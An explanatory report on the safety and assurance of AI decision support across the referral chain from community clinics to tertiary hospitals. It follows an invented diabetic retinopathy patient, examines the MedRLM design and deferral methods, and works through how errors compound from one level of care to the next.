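# AI Decision Support in Referral from Community Clinics to Tertiary Hospitals: Safety and Assurance

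## How patients move from community screening to tertiary hospitals, and where AI enters

Health systems organize care in levels. The lowest level is community and primary care, which includes home visits, village clinics and general practices. Secondary hospitals, which many countries call district hospitals, take patients whom a clinic cannot treat, and tertiary hospitals offer specialist care to patients from a whole region or country. A referral sends a patient, with information about them, from one level to another. It depends on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Health workers used to base that decision on what they could see, hear and measure in the room. Some now also have decision support, which is software that advises them but leaves the decision to them. For example, it may analyze a photograph of the eye and advise whether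 the patient should see a specialist.

### Levels of care and who works at them

The number of levels of care varies by country. *Cardiovascular Disease Care Beyond the Cardiologist* describes six in Kenya, where community health workers, nurses, clinical officers and general doctors provide primary care at the lower three, and specialists join them in the hospitals above. China has three levels. *How to promote orderly access to medical care* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes hospitals at the top level as having 500 or more beds.

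Community health workers visit homes, screen people and send them to a clinic. They are a very mixed group, and the international classification of occupations does not count them as health professionals, according to WHO's *Integrating community health workers into health systems* (2025). Clinical officers do much of a doctor's work after a shorter training, which takes three years in Malawi according to *Improving healthcare delivery at a district hospital through teaching interns*. *Family Health Clinical Officers* (Linley, 2024) reports that Kenya had only about 200 family physicians for more than 54 million people, so clinical officers provided much of its primary care. General practitioners are doctors who treat common illnesses and, in many countries, decide who sees a specialist. Specialists work in one field, such as eye care for ophthalmologists.

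The "clinician" expected to catch a bad AI recommendation may be any of these people. A study in which ophthalmologists overrule a faulty program is therefore weak evidence that a community health worker alone with a tablet would do the same.

"District hospital" is also an imprecise term. Willows, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *First referral hospitals in low-resource settings*, collected 404 separate expectations about the clinical services such hospitals should offer, and found that national policies differed considerably. So advice to "refer to the district hospital" may be sound in one country but send the patient to a hospital without the right equipment in another.

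### What a referral carries, and who needs one

The South African Department of Health's *Referral Policy for South African Health Services and Referral Implementation Guidelines* (2020) sets out the minimum contents of a referral form: the patient's name, age and gender, the complaint, the examination and its findings, tests, diagnosis and treatment so far, all current medicines, any special equipment needed, the reason for referral, the receiving institution and the referring clinician's name. Emergency referrals are for threats to life, limb or eyesight, urgent referrals are for conditions that could become serious without prompt attention, and all others are routine. The referring and receiving facilities both keep a register, which should also record whether the referral was appropriate. Once a hospital has completed its part of the care, it sends the patient back to a lower-level facility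 in a "down referral".

The same department lists inconsistent feedback between levels among the weaknesses of its system. This matters because a clinic that never hears what the hospital found cannot learn whether its own referrals, or those its software recommended, were right.

In some countries, including the United Kingdom and Spain, patients usually need a referral from a general practitioner to see a specialist. This arrangement, called gatekeeping, is meant to keep specialists free for complex cases. However, *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?* cites links with late diagnosis and lower cancer survival in European countries with strong gatekeeping, and finds no clear saving in national health spending.

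In Japan, patients may go to any hospital. In *Changes in Referral Rates After the Mandate of Charging Additional Fees*, Iba, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026) examined 405,087 first visits to larger hospitals in one prefecture between 2014 and 2022 and found that only 38.9% of the patients had a referral. The share rose by about five percentage points when regional hospitals with 500 or more beds had to start charging patients without a referral at least 5,000 yen. China has no compulsory referral either, and *Two‐Way Referrals in Chinese Medical Consortia* describes patients bypassing the lower levels for large medical centres. In a 2018 survey that Li and colleagues analyse, 8.5% of people went straight to a tertiary hospital for a recent illness (14.1% in cities and 2.7% in the countryside). South African hospitals may charge a by-pass fee for an inappropriate self-referral, but they may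 not turn anyone away. Where many patients skip the clinic, AI there can affect only those who attend, who may not be typical of all patients.

### One patient's route

Mrs Banda, an invented patient, is 58, has had type 2 diabetes for eleven years and sees well. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can become advanced before it affects sight, so programmes screen people who have noticed nothing wrong. According to WHO's *Diabetic retinopathy screening*, the purpose is to find those at higher risk of sight-threatening disease in time for early treatment. Mrs Banda's country is also invented, with hospital levels based on South Africa's and screening rules based on England's, where the flowchart *Diabetic eye screening (DES)* (2024) sets out thirteen steps from invitation to hospital.

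A nurse at the community clinic photographs both of Mrs Banda's retinas, and software can already help her take the pictures. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, equipped ten Danish general practices with a camera that automates the zoom, the capture and the flash. Heart ultrasound needs more help, because the picture depends on how the user holds the probe. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes software that in 2020 became the first the US regulator authorised to guide users in taking medical images. Eight nurses new to ultrasound used it to scan 240 hospital patients, and experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for a basic look at the heart's main pumping chamber and the fluid around the heart. Results were worse in the rural and remote communities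 covered by *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, where 72% of images from one position on the chest and 55% from another were of diagnostic quality. The two studies scored quality differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to what changes outside a hospital.

Mrs Banda's left photograph is blurred. Judging image quality is the next task AI can do. The software in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* sorts retinal images into three classes and withholds the worst from grading. Under the English rules, a failed attempt leads to another try or to an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, but a person or the software has to notice the failure first. The Danish software could return a grey result for a poor image but never did, while human experts found 18.6% of the images impossible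 to grade. If a bad photograph is graded anyway, its result looks like any other. Mrs Banda's nurse notices the blur and takes the picture again.

The next step is classification, in which a person or a program looks for signs of retinopathy and assigns a grade. Mwangi and Bascaran (2023), in *Preventing vision loss due to diabetic retinopathy*, note that most settings now train allied health staff, and even people from outside health work, to do this because there are so many images. The programme's rules set the grade at which a patient should be referred, and disease at or above that threshold is called referable. Mrs Banda's right eye shows small haemorrhages and fragile new blood vessels. The new vessels are a sign of advanced retinopathy, which can blind her, and put her well above the threshold.

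Advising on urgency is a separate task from classification. Under the English standards in *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways*, a service should issue at least 95% of its urgent referrals within two weeks of screening and at least 90% of its routine ones within three weeks. Mrs Banda's referral is urgent because she has new vessels. The Danish software counts red lesions but does not detect new vessels, so a program of that kind could flag her for the haemorrhages and miss the reason her referral is urgent.

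The nurse now needs a referral letter, and a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, can draft one from the clinic's record. The obvious dangers are that the draft leaves out a medicine or includes a finding that nobody made. The next doctor will have trouble detecting either error, since most of what they know about the patient comes from the letter.

In England, the screening service refers patients directly to a hospital eye department. Mrs Banda goes first to a district hospital, as South African clinic patients normally do. A doctor there examines her but has no laser, so he or she writes a second letter referring her to the tertiary eye hospital. If the clinic's letter had wrongly described her case as routine, the district hospital might have booked her for three months later, and the tertiary hospital would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. An error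 like this, which causes or hides errors at later levels of care, is called an error cascade.

At the tertiary hospital the patient joins a queue, and sorting that queue is the last step on her route where AI can be used. Under the English guidance on hospital referrals, *Diabetic eye screening* (2024), a hospital clinician sets priorities by looking at the screening images again. This review does not count as a consultation, and an urgent patient must still see someone in person. The hospital becomes responsible for the patient when it acknowledges receipt of the referral. Meanwhile the screening service stops inviting her for routine photographs, so if the hospital loses track of her, no routine invitation will bring her back. The screening service must therefore check on such patients at least once every 12 months.

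An ophthalmologist finally does the full examination and makes the diagnosis. Treatment is usually laser, eye injections of a drug that limits blood vessel growth, or both, and takes more than one session. When her eyes are stable, Mrs Banda returns to regular checks.

### Three families of system

The program that graded Mrs Banda's photograph is a classifier that takes one kind of input from one sensor and returns one of a few answers, which in the Danish study were green, yellow, red or grey. This makes its mistakes easy to count, but it also means the program misses anything it wasn't built to grade. The ophthalmologists in the Danish study recorded other eye findings, including signs of glaucoma and cataract, in 96 of 183 patients. Some classifiers advise a health worker, but *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* describes others that issue a referral recommendation without human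 oversight, which stretches the term "decision support".

LLM advisers for staff take a plain-language description of the patient and reply in plain language with possible diagnoses, a level of urgency, or advice on where to refer. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model looks up documents, such as national guidelines, and bases its answers on them. An LLM adviser can take into account Mrs Banda's blood pressure, her medicines and the distance to the hospital, as well as the grade of her retinopathy. However, its answers are harder to assess, because the right advice can come with a wrong reason or a citation that does not support it.

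Chatbots for patients ask about symptoms and suggest where to go before any health worker is involved. The same person supplies the facts and reads the advice, usually without the training to question it. These tools need not use LLMs or any other AI. Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, interviewed staff of a Swedish digital clinic that had tried three questionnaire systems. Only one had AI-driven questions, and the clinic had dropped one of the three over safety concerns. Parts of Britain's National Health Service already use AI at first contact, though RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that little is known about how well it works.

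### The basic measures

Krogh and colleagues' results supply real numbers for the three commonest measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags: specialists found retinopathy in 19 images and the software flagged 14 of them, or 73.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 286 of 317 images, or 90.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and of the 45 images that the software flagged only 14 showed any, or 31.1%. (The study counted images, and it counted any retinopathy, including disease too mild to refer. With 19 diseased images the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 51% to 88%.)

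Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. In the Danish practices, about one image in eighteen showed retinopathy. If one in five had, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 65%. A program that moves from a hospital's diabetes clinic to a village can therefore start producing mostly false alarms even if the software stays the same.

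Under-referral is failing to refer a patient who needs it, as when the clinic tells Mrs Banda to come back next year. Over-referral is referring a patient who does not need it, such as a neighbour with healthy eyes who loses a day's wages on the trip. Referral uptake is the share of referred patients who attend the appointment, so if a clinic refers 100 people and 60 attend, uptake is 60%. The trial protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* measures uptake by having staff search medical and hospital records eight weeks after screening and telephone patients where necessary.

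Evidence grounding is the degree to which a recommendation is supported by the patient's data and by the sources it cites. "Refer urgently" is well grounded for Mrs Banda if her photograph shows new vessels and the cited guideline classifies new vessels as urgent. It is badly grounded if the guideline is about cataract, even though the advice happens to be right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, as when the nurse sees a green result and stops questioning the blurred photograph. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct warning. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, count both among the ways a system's errors lead to harm.

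### Assurance and the evidence for it

Assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that a system is safe for a stated use. Good results on images taken by expert photographers through dilated pupils are a reason to trust a classifier under those conditions, but a much weaker reason to trust it in a village clinic with a new camera. The nurse, the hospital and the regulator need evidence they can inspect, because a developer's private confidence is no help to them.

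Theory and calculation can show what would follow from given error rates at each level of care, but not what those rates are. Accuracy studies can estimate the rates by comparing a system's output with an expert's on real patients. Tests on written cases show whether an LLM gives the right advice when the case includes all the facts, and citation checks show whether the sources it cites support that advice.

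To learn whether patients benefit, researchers need randomised trials, which assign patients or clinics by chance to AI or to usual care. Such trials are scarce in primary care. Naye and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2025 and found 11 studies that compared AI decision support with usual practice. Four were randomised, and all four had a high risk of bias. Only two of the 11 had specified safety outcomes in advance. None reported how often clinicians followed or overrode the advice, so researchers have to study this in experiments that deliberately give clinicians both correct and incorrect advice and record what they do.

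Observing deployed systems can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. This includes incident reports and silent-mode studies, in which a system runs on live patients' data without showing its output to the people treating them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for Mrs Banda's clinic would have to cover the camera, the nurse, both letters and the hospital's queue as well as the classifier.

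## A published design for the whole referral chain

The programs on Mrs Banda's route each do one job, such as grading a photograph or drafting a letter. *MedRLM* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) proposes one system for the whole route, which would monitor a patient's sensor readings, look up evidence, estimate the risk and recommend where to send the patient. This single-author preprint from June 2026 presents only a design. The complete system had not yet run on the hospital data chosen for it, so there are no figures for its accuracy. The paper's only scores are for older methods of predicting deaths in intensive care, included as a baseline for later tests.

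The MedRLM paper gives formulas for the system's safeguards, so a reader can work out how each could fail. This makes MedRLM a clear example, though not a leading system.

LLMs can overlook facts in the middle of a long text, so MedRLM keeps the patient's record outside the model and splits a question such as "does she need the tertiary hospital?" into smaller ones about symptoms, history, images, sensor readings, guidelines and local services. If a smaller question is still too complex, the system splits it again. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), which Aueawatthanaphisut cites for this approach, found that repeated splitting helped most with searches through structured material such as computer code. It helped less with questions about documents and past conversations, which are more like clinical notes than code is.

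### The sensor trigger

A pulse of 82 is ordinary for most adults but may be unusual for one particular person. MedRLM therefore compares each reading with the patient's own baseline. In the simplest version, the system takes the distance between a reading and the patient's average, divides it by the standard deviation (SD, the typical size of that patient's ups and downs) and squares the result. It does this for each measurement and adds up the squares. If the total passes a threshold, the system rechecks the patient's symptoms, history, images and guidelines. (The full formula also allows for measurements that tend to rise and fall together.)

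Suppose Mrs Banda wears a sensor at home. Her pulse averages 70 with an SD of 5, and her oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen her blood carries, averages 97% with an SD of 1. One morning the sensor records 82 and 95%. Her pulse is 2.4 SDs high and her saturation is 2 SDs low, and the squares of these, 5.76 and 4, add up to a score of 9.76. If the two measurements vary independently and follow the usual bell curve, 99% of her ordinary readings score below 9.21, so a system with that cut-off would start a recheck. Neither change alone would have reached the cut-off, and the method's main strength is that it catches such combinations.

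The same cut-off also flags 1% of ordinary readings. With hourly readings, 1,000 healthy people produce 24,000 readings a day and about 240 false triggers, or roughly one per person every four days. Raising the cut-off to 13.82 would reduce that to 24 a day, but it would also miss Mrs Banda's 9.76. The real rate would probably be higher, since the effects of stairs and loose sensors don't follow a bell curve. A false trigger in MedRLM starts an analysis, not an alarm, so it need not take up a nurse's time. However, each analysis is another chance to give wrong advice, and the system cannot recommend doing nothing, since its mildest recommendation is education in self-care.

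A more serious problem arises when a patient is already ill when the baseline is set. A man with untreated lung disease, whose saturation has been 90% for as long as he has worn the sensor, scores zero at 90%. If the system kept updating his baseline, it could also miss a slow decline. Deterioration is also harder to detect in patients whose readings vary widely. If Mrs Banda's SDs were twice as large, her readings that morning would score only 2.44. Squaring also ignores the direction of a change, so a pulse of 58 with a saturation of 99% would score 9.76, the same as her worrying readings that morning.

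### The evidence graph

MedRLM stores evidence as a graph of linked facts. Each piece combines an observation about the patient, a source that supports it and a standard definition. In Mrs Banda's case these might be the new vessels in her right eye, the guideline that classes them as urgent and the definition of a new vessel. A doctor at the district hospital could then trace the advice back to the photograph, which an ordinary referral letter doesn't allow.

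The system scores each item to decide how much it should count. An item gains points for similarity to the question, relevance to the patient and a credible source, and loses points for age and for conflict with other evidence. The system then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so the weights can only rank what the search has found. If the search returns three passages, they share the full weight whether they are about cataract or retinopathy.

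The deduction for conflict can also work against the patient. If four earlier notes describe healthy eyes and today's photograph shows new vessels, the photograph conflicts with everything else. Whether the deduction for the notes' age makes up for this depends on weights that the paper does not specify.

Aueawatthanaphisut adds a safety penalty during training, which lowers the system's score if its recommendation falls outside the referral rules or if its evidence trail is empty. The penalty for an empty trail doesn't apply to one that contains a single irrelevant guideline, so citation quality needs to be measured separately. The safety penalty also applies only in training, and the published algorithm has no step for rejecting unsupported advice once the system is running.

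### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

MedRLM's uncertainty score has four parts: how far the leading diagnosis falls short of certainty, how much the estimated risk varies when the system analyses the case several times, how far the model's stated confidence falls short of 100%, and how much the evidence conflicts. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system either repeats the analysis or sends the case to a clinician, but the paper gives no rule for choosing between them. The published algorithm then selects a referral anyway, so the clinician could receive a doubtful case with a recommendation already attached and might not catch an error in it.

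The score also depends heavily on agreement. Suppose five runs all classify Mrs Banda's case as routine, each with 95% probability and 95% stated confidence, and find no conflicting evidence. With equal weights of 0.25, the uncertainty score is 0.025, close to the minimum, although every run has missed the new vessels. Even strong disagreement adds little to the score, because the variance of numbers between zero and one cannot exceed 0.25. Runs split evenly between "no risk" and "certain disease" would add only about 0.06.

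Unanimous mistakes are common enough to matter, at least in small models. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a model answer each medical exam question eight times. In one set, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. In a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The leading models are far larger and would make fewer mistakes on such exams. But asking any model again is a weaker check than asking a second doctor, because every run comes from the same training.

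Using two different models helps less than one might hope. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models and found that pairs gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only about 9% of the clinical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, found that agreement between two models was reliable for messages that needed only self-care advice, but not for those that needed urgent review by a clinician, where a referral system most needs reliability.

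A model's own decision about when to hold back is also unreliable. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, could decline to answer medical questions but never did, even on altered questions where about 40% of its answers were wrong. Newer models do hold back, but not in the same cases. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three recent models 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, most of them incomplete, and let each model diagnose, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 cases. When given all the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 still asked for more information in half of them. A hospital that replaced one model with another could therefore change its clinicians' workload even if it kept the same threshold.

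One remedy, tested by Wang and colleagues, is to search for evidence against each unanimous answer, show it to the model and ask again. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5%, so a change was some evidence of error, but most wrong answers stayed the same. The researchers combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other. They could then release 55% of the unanimous answers and hold back the rest. Of the released answers, 9.0% were wrong.

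Their method has a mathematical guarantee on the error rate, which holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examined a related guarantee for software that traces blood vessels in retinal images, using three databases with different cameras and populations. The guarantee could fail when the software moved from one database to another. A clinic would need to check the threshold on its own patients.

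### Other designs that defer, and how far researchers have tested them

*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to lung nodules, which are small growths seen on scans and are occasionally cancer. It adjusts an LLM's stated confidence to match the model's record on past cases. If the adjusted probability of cancer is too close to 50%, the LLM hands the nodule over to a "specialist", which in this study was a second AI model, so no clinician was involved. The LLM settled 76.5% of cases in one public dataset without handing them over. It worked from descriptions generated from standard radiological ratings of each nodule, not from the scans themselves, and a village clinic would not have those ratings.

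In a Dutch design for breast screening, the AI alone decides whether to recall a woman when it is confident, and radiologists read the remaining mammograms twice, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The researchers tested the design on 41,469 existing mammograms from 2003 to 2018, so the test did not affect any woman's care. In RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation*, Verboom, one of the developers, called for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

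The best-tested design does a much narrower job than MedRLM. *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes software studied in Hong Kong that looks for swelling at the centre of the retina. Flat photographs show this swelling poorly, so the software reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in depth. It rejects poor scans and marks doubtful results as uncertain. The team first ran it in silent mode on 603 patients at a tertiary hospital. The software could not grade 7.2% of the scans and marked 4.4% of the rest as uncertain.

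A randomised trial followed, with 276 people whose screening photographs had suggested swelling. All 139 people in the control group were referred, as usual, and 43 of them had the disease. In the other group of 137, the software marked 39 people as diseased and 17 as uncertain, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026), whose researchers developed the software. Ophthalmologists then took its report into account and referred 54 people, including all 41 who had the disease.

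Over-referrals fell from 69.1% to 24.1% of all referrals, a large reduction. The evidence on under-referral is weaker. With only 41 diseased patients, a true miss rate of up to about 9% remains plausible. For ethical reasons, everyone in the trial saw a specialist regardless of the referral decision, so the trial measured those decisions but not what happens to patients who are not referred. The trial also had ophthalmologists available to review uncertain cases. A community clinic would need to arrange for someone qualified to do this before adopting the software.

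### Choosing where to send the patient

MedRLM chooses between self-care education, follow-up in primary care, a remote consultation with a specialist, and referral to a tertiary hospital. For each option, it estimates the clinical benefit, then subtracts the burden on the health system and a penalty for delay. It recommends the option with the highest total. The options do not include the district hospital, Mrs Banda's first stop, or distinguish between urgent and routine referrals.

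Some weighing of this kind is unavoidable, because a clinic that refers everybody fills the specialist's queue, and the patients who need treatment soonest wait longer. But the formula can give equally ill patients different advice. Suppose two women have the same new vessels. For both, a remote consultation by video, which cannot deliver laser treatment, has a benefit of 7, a burden of 1 and a delay penalty of 1, for a total of 5. Tertiary referral has a benefit of 10 and no delay penalty, but its burden is 3 if the hospital has free appointments and 6 if it is full. If the first woman's hospital has free appointments and the second's is full, referral scores 7 for the first and 4 for the second, so the formula recommends referral for the first woman and a video consultation for the second.

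Her nurse would see only the recommendation and might conclude that she didn't need the hospital. The health system would lose information too, since a shortage of specialists would look like low demand for them. It would be safer to show the clinically best option first, and then any change made for lack of capacity.

The formula counts red flags, the warning signs that normally call for urgent action, towards the benefit, so a large enough burden can outweigh them. The paper gives no values or common scale for benefit, burden and delay. Whoever installs the system would have to decide how much delay to accept for a free hospital bed.

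### The missing referral labels

To train or test the referral choice, researchers need cases labeled with the right answer. Aueawatthanaphisut selected several large real datasets, including records of 364,627 people from one Boston hospital and more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States. None was built around referrals from community clinics, and the author acknowledges that public datasets rarely label such referrals.

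This is partly because hospital data usually begin when the patient arrives. The decision to refer her was made earlier and is recorded in another institution's files. A patient whom the clinic wrongly kept at home may never appear in the hospital's data. The right answer is also a judgement about what would have been best for the patient, which routine measurements don't provide.

Aueawatthanaphisut suggests stand-ins such as admission to intensive care, death in hospital and readmission. A system could predict all these outcomes well and still give bad referral advice. Mrs Banda, for example, needs an urgent referral to save her sight, but her eye disease will not put her in intensive care or kill her, so the stand-ins would label her as a patient who could have stayed at the clinic. A timely referral may prevent a death and therefore look unnecessary, while a patient with an incurable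 illness may die even though they had nothing to gain from a tertiary hospital. Admission to intensive care also depends partly on whether a bed is free.

Real referral labels exist in some places. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) used data from the electronic referral system of a Brazilian state, where staff called gatekeepers either authorise a referral or ask the clinic for more information. The researchers extracted 66,711 referrals and excluded 18,373 because untrained gatekeepers had assessed them without the official protocols. They trained a model on the gatekeepers' decisions and tested it on 1,750 other referrals that two experienced doctors had reviewed.

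The two doctors agreed on 79.8% of these referrals, with a kappa of only 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The gatekeepers' decisions matched the doctors' final consensus only 52.2% of the time, which suggests that the labels the model had learned from were unreliable. The model matched the consensus more often, at 71.6%, but it identified only 54.2% of the referrals that warranted immediate authorisation, compared with 89.7% for the gatekeepers. The data include only patients whom a doctor wanted to refer, so even the consensus labels cannot show which patients the clinics failed to refer.

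## How errors add up from one level of care to the next

Patients whom the clinic never refers are only one of the losses along a referral chain. Others get a referral but never reach the hospital, and some reach it only for a doctor there to miss the disease as well. A patient is treated only if every step goes right, so the chance of treatment is a product:

*share of people with the disease whom the AI flags × share of those who attend × share of those whom a second check confirms*

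Each step's success rate counts only the patients who passed the step before it, so the rates multiply, and a chain of fairly good steps can perform badly. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, only 51% of patients get through all three.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, and 500 of them have referable disease. The AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the second check, a hospital examination, has 95% for both. These numbers are hypothetical, and software can do worse in the field, as the 73.7% sensitivity in the Danish practices suggests. The attendance rate of 51.5% comes from a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* of diabetic retinopathy. The example assumes that people attend at the same rate whether or not they have the disease.

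| Step | With referable disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 500 | 9,500 |
| Flagged by the AI | 450 | 950 |
| Attend the hospital | 232 | 489 |
| Confirmed at the second check | 220 | 24 |

Only 220 of the 500 people with the disease, or 44%, reach treatment. Of the other 280, the AI missed 50, about 218 did not attend, and the second check missed about 12.

A perfect AI would get about 245 people to treatment, 25 more than the old software. Raising attendance from 51.5% to a little over 57% would achieve the same gain without changing the software. A programme choosing between a better classifier and paying patients' bus fares should at least make this comparison.

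The example also understates the losses, because it ends at one hospital. Mrs Banda has to make a second trip, from the district hospital to the tertiary one. If 80% of the confirmed patients made that trip, 176 people would reach treatment, or 35%.

If the disease is rarer and only 1% of those screened have it, the AI flags 90 people with the disease and 990 without it, so its positive predictive value falls from 32% to about 8%. The chance that a person with the disease reaches treatment stays at 44%, because prevalence isn't a factor in that product. But the hospital now examines about 13 people for each one it correctly confirms, up from about three. Although its doctors are as good as before, more than a third of the people it confirms as having the disease are actually healthy, up from a tenth.

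### When the hospital runs out of appointments

The product is correct only if the hospital can see everyone who comes. Suppose the figures in the table cover three months of screening, and the hospital has 600 appointments in that period for the 721 people who want one. That leaves 121 people waiting at the end. If the hospital sees patients in order of arrival, about 39 of those waiting have the disease. If this continues for a year, the queue grows to 484 and a new patient waits about ten weeks. Some patients will give up, and the programme will record this as poor attendance.

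The remedies interfere with each other. Raising attendance to 75% would leave 1,050 people needing the same 600 appointments. Raising the AI's specificity from 90% to 92.5% would stop the original queue from growing, even with no change in sensitivity.

Most programmes can't simply switch to software with higher specificity, but they can raise the score at which their software flags a patient. This cuts referrals but misses more disease. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI for reading chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, call this threshold a policy for allocating resources. They cite a large project in the Philippines, where raising it from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many missed cases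 to accept in exchange for a shorter queue, and a programme that keeps the default setting is accepting the supplier's decision.

Hospitals can also sort the queue by urgency. If the sorting is right, all 232 people with the disease get an appointment and the healthy ones wait. But sorting makes a wrong label more harmful. A patient whom the clinic wrongly marked as routine would have waited ten weeks in a plain queue, but may wait much longer in a sorted one because new urgent patients keep going ahead of her.

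Queues like this already exist without AI. Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, cite work in primary care where only a minority of referred children received a developmental assessment in a useful time unless clinics redesigned the pathway. A screening tool that finds more such children would lengthen their wait unless the number of assessors also increased.

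### Whether a second reader is a second check

The hospital's examination can't help the 50 people the AI missed, because the clinic has sent them home. Finding them requires checking the people the AI cleared.

Suppose a trained nurse looks at the photographs of all 8,600 of them. If she judges independently and catches 80% of diseased eyes, she recovers 40 of the 50. If she defers to the AI and catches only 20%, she recovers 10. Her workload is the same either way. After the losses at the later steps, the independent nurse gets about 20 more people to treatment and the deferring nurse about 5. (She will also make false alarms. If she wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, she adds about 430 referrals to a hospital that is already short of appointments.)

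The AI misses 10% of cases and the nurse misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives the correct share of cases missed by both, 2%, only if the nurse is equally likely to miss a case whether or not the AI missed it. With the deferring nurse, 8% of cases are missed by both.

The nurse and the AI may make the same error because the nurse defers to the AI. A clinic can reduce this by hiding the AI's result until the nurse has recorded her own. They may also make the same error because a case is hard for both, for example when a faint lesion appears in a blurred photograph. Hiding the result does not help with these cases, and the nurse would need new information, such as another photograph or an OCT scan. A programme can estimate how often both miss disease by having an expert examine a sample of the people whom both have cleared.

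### Labels that travel with the patient

A hospital doctor gets new information by examining the patient, but has usually read the referral letter first. If the letter says that Mrs Banda has cataract, the doctor may look for cataract, find a little, and stop there. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to fix on early information and adjust too little to what comes later. Multiplying the error rates of the two checks leaves out this effect, because it assumes the second check is equally good for every patient.

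*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) measured anchoring in a randomised trial with a mannequin that simulated a heart attack. The "patient" told some physicians that his family doctor considered it an emergency, and told others that the family doctor had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The heart attack was recognised by 20 of the 21 physicians who weren't given the wrong diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 23 who were, even though the second group had an extra minute. The difference was larger among medical students, 92% of whom recognised it without the wrong diagnosis and 27% with it. Participants seldom asked the questions that would have tested the family doctor's diagnosis, and the students who misdiagnosed the patient knew as much as those who didn't.

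The physicians' part of the trial was small and stopped early, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Of the 23 physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 still either reached the right one or ordered an electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that would probably have led them to it. The results can still be used to make a rough estimate of the possible harm. If one letter in ten in the worked example carried a wrong diagnosis, and this cut the second check's sensitivity from 95% to 65% for those patients, about 7 more people would go untreated.

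An experiment with fictional referral letters found no loss of accuracy when the letters suggested a wrong diagnosis. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six letters, two of which contained a wrong suggestion. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 51% on those letters and 46% on letters with no suggestion, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did consider fewer possible diagnoses after either a correct or a wrong suggestion, listing an average of 1.4 after a wrong one and 1.9 when there was none.

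Staal and colleagues think inexperience may have protected the interns, because beginners reason more deliberately. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Meyer's students, who were also beginners and did worst of all. A more likely explanation is that the letters already contained the findings, whereas Meyer's participants had to think to ask for them. If so, a wrong label does the most damage when it determines which questions the doctor asks and which tests they order.

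Hospital records fit this explanation. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage nurse's note of the reason for the visit mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for other differences, doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for a clot in the lung, compared with 13.4% of the rest, and tested them about 15 minutes later. Within 30 days, the share found to have a clot was almost the same in both groups, at 1.2% and 1.1%, so mentioning heart failure in the note seems to have delayed the diagnosis rather than prevented it.

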